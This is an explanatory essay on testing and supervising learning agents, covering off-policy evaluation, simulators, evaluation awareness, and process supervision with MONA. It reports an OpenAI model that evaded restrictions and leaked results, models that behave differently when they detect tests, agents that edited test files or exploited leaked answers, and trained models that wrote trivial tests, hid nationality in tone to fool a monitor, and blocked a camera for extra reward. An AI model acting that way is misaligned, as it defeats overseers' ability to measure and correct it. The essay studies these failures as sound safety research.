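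### Whether to freeze the policy

David Silver and Richard Sutton made the broadest case for agents that continue to learn during use in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that training on human-written data is reaching its limits, because such data can't contain discoveries that people haven't made yet. They propose that agents instead learn over months or years from the results of their own actions, with rewards that come from the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. They expect this to help with safety in some ways, since an agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour worries people and change it. But they concede that people will have fewer chances to step in when agents act autonomously for long periods.

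The argument for freezing a policy is that engineers can test it before release, record how it fails and know that the policy in use is the one they tested. An agent that updates itself after the test may no longer behave as it did. Lyft's team acknowledged that it is hard to trust an algorithm that can update itself.

Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy isn't a safe alternative, because the world changes around it. The shop's policy lost a third of its value even though the program didn't change. Test results can also go out of date while the policy stays the same, because they describe the policy under the conditions of the test.

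This is a strong argument against freezing a policy forever, but few people propose that. They usually freeze a policy, watch its performance and retrain it when necessary. The regret argument gives a rough estimate of how much reward this loses. In the earlier example, with 10,000 steps and a total change of 10, a policy frozen at the start could lose nearly 1 a step in the worst case. A system could instead work in rounds of about 180 steps, trying out the actions for the first 30 or so and then using the best one until the next round. It would lose about 0.18 a step, compared with about 0.1 for a system that never stops learning, so periodic retraining provides most of the benefit of continual learning.

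Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a form of continual learning. They object that people usually decide when to retrain, so the system adapts only to changes they notice. Human involvement may be an advantage for safety, because each retraining gives people a chance to catch a system that has begun to game its reward.

Gazi and colleagues propose a middle way for systems that deal with people, such as health apps. The agent learns during use, within a design that people have fixed. Between periods of use, researchers analyse the data and revise the design, including what the agent observes and what it is rewarded for. An agent can adjust how often it prompts a particular patient, but it can't detect that its reward has stopped measuring health.

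If a system learns continuously, its tests have to keep up with its updates. Behdin and colleagues recommend constant monitoring and a fixed backup policy to take over if the learner behaves badly. Before releasing its new matching system worldwide, Lyft repeatedly switched between it and the old one and compared the results. Cursor deploys a new version of its model every two hours, so by the time a day-long test finishes, the company has released about a dozen newer versions.

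## Testing a learned controller before it is relied on

A short test can make the wrong policy look best even if every measurement is correct. Starting with loyal customers, a shop that always charges the high price earns 13 in two weeks, while one that always charges the fair price earns 12. After three weeks, the high price has earned 16, the fair price 18 and the alternating policy 21. Alternating leads again after five weeks and after seven, and the fair price stays ahead of both only from the tenth week. An owner who adds up profits could choose any of the three policies, depending on when the test ends.

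The owner could shorten the test by including the value of the customers who remain at the end. At a discount factor of 0.9, having loyal customers is worth 60 and having few customers is worth 55. Two weeks of high prices then score $10 + 2.7 + 0.81 \times 55 = 57.25$, compared with 60 for fair prices, so the test correctly ranks fair prices higher. But the owner would need a long test to find those two values, and a long test exposes real customers to policies that may be bad.

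### Evaluating a policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation avoids new trials by estimating a policy's return from records that a different policy produced. The usual tool is importance sampling, which gives each recorded trajectory a weight. In the notation of *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022), the weight is

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

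where $\pi_e$ is the policy under evaluation, $\pi_b$ is the policy that produced the records, and $H$ is the number of steps. Multiplying each trajectory's return by its weight and averaging the results gives an estimate that is correct on average. This requires that the old policy sometimes took every action the new one would take.

Suppose a coin toss set the price every week, and the owner wants to evaluate a fixed 20-week plan. Each week that matches the plan multiplies a trajectory's weight by 2, and a single mismatch makes it zero. Only about one trajectory in $2^{20}$, or about a million, matches the plan in all 20 weeks. With 10,000 recorded trajectories, there is a 99% chance that none matches and the estimate is zero. If one does match, the estimate is about 105 times the true return.

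The problem is milder when the two policies are similar. If the new policy charges the fair price 60% of the time instead of 50%, those 10,000 trajectories are about as informative as 4,600 from the new policy over 20 weeks, but only about 200 over 100 weeks. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this the "curse of horizon". According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), no method avoids it in general when there are very many states, without further assumptions.

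One common improvement weights each week's profit only by the ratios up to that week, so the third week's profit gets a weight of at most 8 instead of a million. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, proved that this doesn't always help and gave conditions under which it does. If a shop always gains 10 in one week and loses 10 in the next, the full weight multiplies a total of zero, so the estimate is exactly right, whereas weighting the two weeks separately adds noise.

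State-based importance sampling leaves out the ratios for states where the choice of action hardly affects the return. If the price matters in only 5 of the 20 weeks, the largest weight falls from a million to 32. The evaluator has to know or estimate which states can be left out.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* instead weights single steps by comparing how often each policy visits a given state and takes a given action. The coverage number in Jia and colleagues' theorem is based on the same comparison. About a quarter of the coin-toss weeks, or 13 a year, are then useful for evaluating the always-fair policy. However, the visit frequencies are hard to estimate without the transition probabilities, and the records must include the true state. If a former manager raised prices whenever a festival filled the town but never recorded the festivals, high prices will look better in the records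 than they are.

### Where simulators mislead

A simulator can produce as many trajectories as the tester wants, including crashes, without hurting anyone. Gazi and colleagues write that deep reinforcement learning's successes have commonly involved extensive interaction with either the real environment or a high-fidelity simulator.

Small errors in a simulator can reverse a decision. Suppose the owner's simulator gives loyal customers a 1 in 5 chance of staying after a high price, when in fact they always leave. With a discount factor of 0.9, alternating between the high and fair prices is worth 62.3 in the simulator, and always charging the fair price is worth 60. The owner therefore switches to alternating, which is really worth only 57.4. Any simulated chance of staying above 1 in 9 would cause the same mistake. To rule out a real chance that high with 95% confidence, the owner would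 have to charge loyal customers the high price 26 times and see them leave every time.

Optimisation makes a simulator's errors more likely to matter, because a search over many policies favours those that do better in simulation than they would in reality. Robot engineers often respond by randomly varying the simulated friction, masses and delays, so that the policy can't depend on one exact setting. This protects against errors within the range they chose, but not against events that the simulator leaves out.

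For language models, people are the hardest part of the environment to simulate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, describes having a new model continue real conversations from which users' identities have been removed. These conversations are a more representative sample than invented test questions. But an older model wrote the earlier replies, so the test misses situations that would arise only if the new model had written them. Expert demonstrations similarly miss the states that a model imitating the expert reaches through its own mistakes.

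### How many clean miles are enough

Serious failures may be too rare to appear in a test at all. If a car causes a death with probability $F$ per mile, independently of other miles, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is about $e^{-nF}$. To show with confidence $C$ that the rate is below $F$, a failure-free test must therefore last

$$n = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{F}$$

miles. At 95% confidence the numerator is about 3. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

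The formula also applies to agents that work on computers. After 3,000 runs without a serious failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. An agent with a rate just below that would still have nearly 1,000 serious failures in a million tasks. The count also applies only to the policy tested, so strictly it starts again after every update.

Testers can evaluate a driving controller in fewer miles by staging dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, then weighting the results by how often each situation occurs in ordinary driving. For example, testers can stage a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van a hundred times a day on a test track, though this may happen only once in 100,000 miles of ordinary driving. The method requires a good estimate of how common each danger is, and it covers only the dangers that testers thought to stage.

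### Testing the parts of a driving system

A modular driving system divides the work among separate parts. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects, prediction estimates where those objects will go, and a planner chooses the car's path. Engineers can check perception against labelled images and prediction against what other drivers actually did. They can also give the planner a correct list of objects and check that it never enters a junction on a red light.

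Testing components separately can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if its perception system misses the person and an independent emergency brake also fails, and each failure happens once in 10,000 encounters. Both fail together once in 100 million encounters. Demonstrating that rate on the whole car would take about 300 million encounters without a collision, while demonstrating the rate for each component would take about 30,000 without a failure.

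This saving depends on the two parts failing independently. If both fail only in fog, which covers 1% of encounters, and each fails in 1% of those, each part still has an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000. But they fail together once in a million encounters, a hundred times the rate found by multiplying the failure rates from their separate tests.

When one network maps camera images directly to steering and braking, engineers lose these intermediate checks. They can still train the network to report the objects it detects, but a correct report doesn't show that the steering depends on it. Retraining the network to fix one fault can also change its behaviour anywhere else, so they have to test the whole system again. But a single network avoids some failures that occur when separate parts pass information to each other. For example, a fixed list of objects may leave out something the planner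 needs, such as a cyclist's glance over the shoulder.

Errors at the boundaries between modules can be fatal. In 2018 an Uber test car with a modular system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. American investigators found that the software kept changing its classification of her and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path correctly. The modular design contributed to the failure, but it also let investigators find the cause in the car's logs.

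Road data from 2025 favour Waymo's, the more modular of two well-known driving systems. Waymo's cars use learned models throughout, but they keep an explicit description of nearby objects and lanes that engineers can inspect. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. The mileage is too low to compare deaths, since we would expect only about 0.6 at the national rate.

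Tesla's driver-assistance system, which the company describes as end-to-end, has no comparable record, because a human driver must supervise it and any crash rate reflects the performance of both the system and the driver. In October 2025 the American road-safety regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations with the system engaged, including running red lights.

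Waymo's cars have broken traffic rules too. The company recalled its software in December 2025 because cars had passed stopped school buses, and federal investigators opened an inquiry in January 2026. The two companies use different sensors, maps and operating areas, so their records can't show how much of the difference comes from modular design.

### Forty tasks without a reset

Standard tests of language-model agents start each task from a fresh state, which makes the results easy to average. In use, an agent often handles one task after another in a single session, and its old files and conversation become part of the state for the next task. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements by giving agents the same tasks, with the same grading, in each. One set of tasks came from a simulated phone, with up to 20 tasks per session, and the other consisted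 of 420 software repairs, with up to 40 per session. Within a repair session, the code was returned to the correct starting version for each task, but the conversation and the agent's own files remained.

On average across the three test settings, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within 2 percentage points of their usual success rates. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points, although it had scored about as well as the other two on separate repair tasks. GPT-5.4 became less consistent on software repairs. Its average fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

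All three models worked less on each task, producing 20% to 60% less text. Some of the omitted work was unnecessary, because an agent that had already explored a code base didn't have to do so again. But agents also kept their earlier mistakes. In one session, an agent wrote a script that stopped reading the phone's contacts after 130 entries, and later tasks reused it. Across 1,574 runs, scripts with a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked whether they had read everything. The tasks may have differed in other ways, so the limit may not explain the whole gap. DeepSeek v4 Pro also altered existing test files 542 times in long sessions, compared with 56 times in separate sessions.

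Froger and colleagues found that all three models did worse on the repair tasks when they could keep up to a million tokens of history than when they kept a shorter, summarised history. With the longer history, DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 15.1 points below its separate-task score. Li and colleagues found that letting agents carry experience between long research tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 but lowered Gemini-3.1-Pro's by 0.017.

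A session without resets can also expose faults in the test itself. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded, a set-up error had left the correct answers accessible to the agents. Agents in long sessions discovered this during the early tasks and solved every task from the third on, whereas agents that started afresh for each task never discovered it.

The team then trained a 30-billion-parameter model, Muse Glimmer, inside long sessions. Each training run began from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens and continued for six tasks. The reward for a task combined its own result with the average result of the tasks after it, so leaving a faulty script behind now lowered the reward. Over training, the average reward rose by 91% on tasks inside long sessions, but by only 3% on the same tasks run separately, because the model already did well on those.

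| Software repairs solved | Separate tasks | One long session |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| Trained on separate tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| Trained on single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Trained on six-task sequences after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% |

None of the training tasks involved software repair, so the gain carried over to a new kind of work. The third row shows that most of the gain came from practice with long histories. Training on sequences added little accuracy but cut the amount of text by 21% to 41%. The fully trained model also resumed checking its work, running 2.7 rounds of testing per repair in long sessions, up from about 1.1. These results come from one model, and its score on separate tasks still overstates its performance in a long session by 6 points.

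### Failures that appeared only in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where tests missed behaviour more serious than a bad script. The company had built a model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. After its usual pre-deployment tests, OpenAI gave a limited number of staff monitored access. The model then began to do things that none of the tests had captured.

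Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes for an hour or more, until it found a way around it. In one case it published results outside the company after being told to share them only internally. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' solutions, which were meant to be private. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually, and only the sequence revealed what it was doing.

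OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs. Training the model to retain them kept its behaviour acceptable for longer. OpenAI also made the model's actions easier for users to see, and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause the session.

To check these safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Access then resumed, and several weeks later the company had seen no serious new cases. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the replays covered known failures, the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, and OpenAI gave no failure rates. A few weeks of limited use without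 a serious new case can rule out only fairly common failures.

The pause worked because the harm was small and the company could still stop the model. OpenAI argues that because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, developers should combine testing with limited, monitored use. That approach assumes that people will be able to recover from the first serious failure.

### The argument that some agents cannot be tested

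Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that this assumption is false for some systems. Their *Science* article concerns long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to better serve a given goal over a long horizon. The main example is a reinforcement learner with a long horizon.

The argument begins with an incentive. An agent that maximises reward over a long period can lose reward if people switch it off or change its goal. If it is capable of preventing them, doing so may be part of its best plan. A tester wants to know whether the agent would act on this, and has two options:

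- The test can offer a real opportunity to escape human control. An agent that would take the opportunity may then succeed, and the test itself causes the disaster.
- The test can offer a false opportunity. An agent that recognises this has a reason to behave well, because good behaviour gets it released into a setting with real opportunities.

The first kind of test is unsafe, and the second is uninformative if the agent recognises it as a test. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should prevent developers from building such agents above a certain level of capability until someone finds a valid way to test them. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, quotes the core proposal: "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs".

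In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen expected that testers could trick an agent into thinking it wasn't being tested, but only until agents could see through the trick. Years of successful experiments on weaker agents wouldn't reveal this problem beforehand, because none of those agents could tell they were in a test.

The conclusion depends on the claims that sufficiently capable agents can recognise tests, that they behave differently as a result, and that the difference makes them look safer than they are. No model available in 2026 is the kind of agent Cohen and colleagues have in mind, but researchers have measured early forms of all three.

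### Can models recognise a test?

There is strong evidence that models can tell tests from ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 records of ordinary use, and asked them to tell the two apart. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of ordinary use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and among each company's closed models, the newest scored highest. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

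These scores measure how well models can tell that they are being tested when asked, but not how often they consider this unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work at Anthropic that looked for signs of this recognition in a model's internal activity. The signs appeared in about 26% of problems from a standard programming test but in under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a model that worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers.

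More realistic tests may not solve this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the most serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody currently gives to models. A model given such a task therefore has good reason to suspect a test, however convincing the details are.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

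The evidence for the second and third claims is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they inserted reasoning about being in a test. Cohen and colleagues fear this pattern.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a similar effect by adding one sentence to a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. The sentence told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's shortcut rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

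In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its score, and giving it a false purpose lowered its score. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps. A model might mistake a safety test for a test of persistence and continue past a warning that it would have respected in real use.

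A model's own statements don't reliably show which of these effects is occurring. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of Apollo Research's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed fewer tests, or it may only have written about them less.

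In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that recognition of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the audit makes the model look better or worse than it is.

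Whether awareness of a test makes a system behave better or worse can decide whether it passes. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the limit for safe use is 10%. If awareness of the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the true rate is 25% and the model should fail. They also prove that an average score over test-like and ordinary situations can't reveal such a gap. A model that behaves perfectly in tests and always badly elsewhere has the same average as one that behaves well half the time everywhere.

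*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that tests can't show why a model's behaviour depends on the setting, because the results look the same whether the model has learned habits that happen to fit test questions or is pursuing a different goal in each setting.

By late 2026, models could usually recognise tests, and they sometimes behaved differently when they did. This makes test scores less reliable as direct estimates of behaviour in use, whether they make a model look safer or less safe than it is. It doesn't show that models hide dangerous plans. Hsu and Arnesen's results are evidence against that explanation for the gaps they measured, because an agent that wanted to look safe would not do worse in safety tests.

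### Replies to the argument

Testers can measure what a model can do instead of what it chooses to do. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, proposes tests of the skills a model would need to deceive its developers. A model that fails them very likely can't scheme successfully, whatever its goals. This avoids the dilemma for weaker models, provided they try their best in the tests. The tests offer no reassurance about models that pass, which are the agents Cohen and colleagues want to restrict.

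Researchers can also look inside the system. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. If this worked reliably, testers could again learn from giving a system a false opportunity. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had created the difference themselves, and outside testers often lack access to a model's internal activity.

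An agent that can't be sure whether a situation is real has some reason to behave well in both cases, but it could still misbehave when a situation is unmistakably real. If 1 in 10,000 tasks is unmistakably real, a million tasks would give it about 100 opportunities to misbehave, none of which would appear in a test. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, notes a simpler version, in which an agent behaves harmlessly until a date by which it will already be in use.

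Osogami accepts the dilemma but disagrees with Cohen and colleagues about what to regulate. They suggest judging capability partly by the resources used in training. Osogami objects that agents now gain much of their ability from computation during use, and would instead limit how many actions an agent may take without human involvement. If sequences of up to 99 actions have proved to carry very little risk, regulators could allow 100, and keep raising the limit in the same way. This approach fits the OpenAI case, where the failures came with longer runs. But it assumes that risk grows gradually with the number of actions, which would not be true of an agent waiting for a particular opportunity.

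Cohen concedes that a ban would also cover some harmless systems, and that safe long-term planners are possible in theory. Cohen has also proposed a design that avoids the problem by shortening the horizon. The agent works with one person in a sealed room, and only the rewards it receives before the door opens count. It can't gain reward by influencing events outside, because the episode ends before its actions can affect them. This restriction would suit a system that answers hard questions, but not the shop's pricing program, which has to set a new price every week and see which customers return.

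## Supervising steps, outcomes and whole trajectories

An agent that runs a shop has to keep acting in the market, so its owner has to supervise it rather than isolate it. The owner can check the outcome, each step, or the record of the whole trajectory.

Suppose the agent manages the shop's website as well as its prices, and the shop still owes its customers 2 a week in refunds. Over three weeks, the agent makes three changes:

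1. The website deletes receipts after 30 days, which protects customers' privacy.
2. Every refund claim has to link to a receipt on the website, which prevents fraud.
3. The refund form opens 31 days after a purchase, which gives customers time to try the goods.

An owner could reasonably approve each change, but together they make refunds impossible.

| What the owner checks | What the owner sees | What the owner misses |
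|---|---|---|
| The result | Profit is up by 2 a week and refund claims have stopped | Why the claims stopped |
| Each step | Three changes, each with a good reason | How the changes combine |
| The whole trajectory | All three changes side by side | Anything outside the record, such as complaints that customers never sent |

A reviewer who remembered the first two changes could still stop the third, but waiting for the complete record will reveal the problem only after customers have lost money. OpenAI added a monitor for its long-running model that reduces this delay by reviewing the trajectory during the session and pausing the session if necessary.

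A judge with a complete record of an agent's work can still misjudge it when the evidence of success lies outside that record. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent repeatedly revised its work while a simulation of users, which the agent could not access, measured whether each revision helped. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the revisions made no difference or did harm. A separate AI judge read the full text, every change and its own earlier verdicts. Of the revisions it accepted, 44% had made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the work itself showed whether it had succeeded, the judge no longer accepted harmful revisions. The pilot was small, but it suggests that a better judge can't make up for missing evidence.

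### The case for supervising process

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), from Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning, argues that developers should reward good steps instead of good results. It draws a comparison with the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, not because they had seen many similar telescopes succeed.

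Their first argument is that some results arrive too late to learn from. Developers can't wait 30 years to train a system on a policy's effects, but a person can judge today whether an analysis of the policy uses sound evidence. If developers rely on outcomes alone, AI will improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos.

The second argument is that training on outcomes can reward gaming. An adviser trained on a company's returns learns whatever raises the measured returns, including ways of corrupting the measurement. An adviser trained to suggest actions that look good to a well-equipped supervisor before they are taken gets no reward for corrupting the measurement. In the shop, the agent would get no reward for raising profit through the three changes, though it could still get reward by making them sound reasonable.

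Stuhlmüller and Byun also saw why developers might abandon the approach. If the owner adjusts all the parts of the modular pricing program together to raise profit, profit will probably rise, but the "loyalty estimate" may no longer estimate loyalty. End-to-end systems had already replaced more structured ones in vision and language. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that a process-based system could protect itself by rejecting changes that made its parts less meaningful. A commenter on the forum version of the essay asked why a company under pressure to improve results would install such a rule, and thought that cheap, reusable parts would be a stronger reason to keep a system modular.

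### What happened in mathematics

Early experiments supported part of this case. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers in school mathematics. Both led to about as many correct answers, but feedback on final answers needed less labelling. To get correct reasoning as well, the researchers needed feedback on steps or a learned model that imitated it. Overall, they reduced wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right answer, they reduced faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

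A year later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues found that supervising steps led to more correct final answers too. In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), they generated many solutions to each problem and used a reward model to select the best. A reward model trained on step labels selected correct solutions more often than one trained on final answers, and the gap widened as the number of solutions grew. OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, but did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

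Since then, many developers have turned to rewards for final answers that a program can check, as in GRPO. Others label each step automatically by how often continuations from it succeed, as Math-Shepherd does. Automatic labels save a lot of work, but they undo the second argument for process supervision, because a step earns credit for leading to a good measured result even if it helps to game the measurement.

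### MONA, one step at a time

Human step labels don't fully solve the problem either, because an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adds up the rewards for all the steps, so an early action still earns credit for whatever it makes possible later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to remove this credit in *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Their method targets multi-step reward hacking, where an undesired strategy needs at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone.

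The training works like this:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. An overseer judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. The trainer adds this approval to the action's immediate reward.
4. The trainer treats the step as a complete episode and updates the policy, so no later reward affects it.

The policy therefore aims for

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + A(s,a) \,\big]$$

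where $r$ is the immediate reward and $A$ is the approval. In the Bellman equation, the discounted value of the next state takes the place of $A$. MONA replaces a value learned from experience with a person's judgement.

In the original shop, with a discount factor of 0.9, an owner who understands the market would value having loyal customers at 60 and having few customers at 55. The owner's approval is 0.9 times these values. When customers are loyal, the fair price then scores 60 and the high price 59.5, as in the Bellman equation, so the program charges the fair price even though it looks only one step ahead.

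The owner doesn't need to know the best policy. Suppose the owner has only charged the high price, and so values loyal customers at 37 and few customers at 30. The fair price still scores higher in both states, 39.3 to 37 with loyal customers and 34.3 to 30 with few. The program therefore learns to always charge the fair price, a policy worth 60. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval correctly reflects the value of some expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as that expert.

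MONA also changes the incentives in the refund case. Under ordinary training, the first change earns credit for the savings that begin two weeks later, worth $0.81 \times 2/(1-0.9) = 16.2$. Under MONA it earns only the owner's approval. If the owner considers it no better than leaving the website alone, the agent has no reason to choose it.

The third change is more difficult because, once the first two are in place, it saves 2 in the same week. MONA therefore rewards it immediately, and the owner has to spot the problem. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can take the early steps of a hack by accident in this way. They prove only that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence its immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

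### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that used language models, both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether they credited earlier actions with later rewards.

In the first, a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An AI grader rewarded correct tests but was not asked to check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. For one list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times using an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It scored higher than the MONA model on its own tests but lower on a separate set of good ones.

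MONA may be only partly responsible for this result. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), an interview with one of MONA's developers, Filan pointed out that trivial tests can also be correct, so a grader that looked only at correctness would give the model no reason to avoid them. Lindner thought the grader probably also favoured more thorough tests, and said the team had not tested a reward for correctness alone. MONA removes the reward for preparing a hack, but the approval still has to favour the good action.

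In the second environment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. After ordinary training, the model scored nearly perfectly and received almost no penalties from a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. It had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its score fell sharply. The same change did not affect the MONA model's score, which was about 0.4.

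The third environment was a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, because the designers want only one. An agent can earn a second reward by blocking the camera with a box first. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the rates from the original team's released data:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
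|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |

MONA also removed the behaviour from an agent that started out always blocking the camera, so it does more than steer an agent away from discovering the hack.

The researchers could also let the agent optimise over several steps before relying on approval. Longer horizons helped when the approval was noisy but made hacking more common. The trade-off isn't always smooth. In one of their toy problems, an agent earns 91 when it looks one step ahead and −91 when it looks two steps ahead.

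### Keeping outcomes out of approval

The overseer has to base approval on a prediction, because checking what happens would restore the incentive that MONA removes. In the loan environment, the researchers tried giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model, letting it decide on the loan, and using the result as the approval. The trained model soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

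Farquhar and colleagues arrange the options by how much they depend on results. The safest option is for overseers to approve only steps that would help them complete the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans the overseers could carry out. The researchers expect that it will often be better for overseers to judge how useful a step would be if the agent continued, since recognising a good plan is easier than inventing one. Overseers could also use a prediction market, but its traders might notice the hidden signal in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score without mentioning why.

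Park and Choi's judge failed because it could not see results, but MONA fails if results determine the approval. The owner can use results to audit the agent without including them in the training reward. But if the owner trains many versions and keeps the ones with the highest yearly profit, this selection again favors agents that pursue long-term results, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments on hidden incentives.

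### What the agent may lose

MONA gives up some measured reward almost by definition, because it doesn't maximise the total. In the loan environment, this loss was harmless, since the lost reward came from using nationality. The more serious drawback is that MONA can miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The standard example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a mistake and later called it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have great difficulty finding such a move.

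Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, had already argued that this drawback would be severe. The essay discusses an earlier version of the idea, in which an auditor occasionally judges a proposed step without the step being carried out. Byrnes accepts that the method removes the incentive it targets, but argues that the agent is then rewarded only for how its next step would look to the auditor and has no incentive to make the project succeed.

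Suppose an agent is designing an aircraft and proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell. The auditor would have to distinguish it from thousands of equally reasonable questions that would not advance the design. Byrnes concludes that an adequate audit could require redoing much of the project. Steps that gather information are especially hard to judge, because their value depends on what the agent still needs to find out.

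The shop example shows how errors in approval lead to losses. With loyal customers, the program charges the fair price only if the owner thinks having loyal customers is worth at least 4.44 more than having few. The true difference is 5. An owner who puts it at 4 gets a program that alternates between the two prices, which is worth 57.4 instead of 60. An owner who puts it at 2 gets one that always charges the high price, which is worth only 37. Small misjudgements reduce the value only slightly in this example, but an owner who greatly undervalues loyalty loses most of the benefit of a long horizon.

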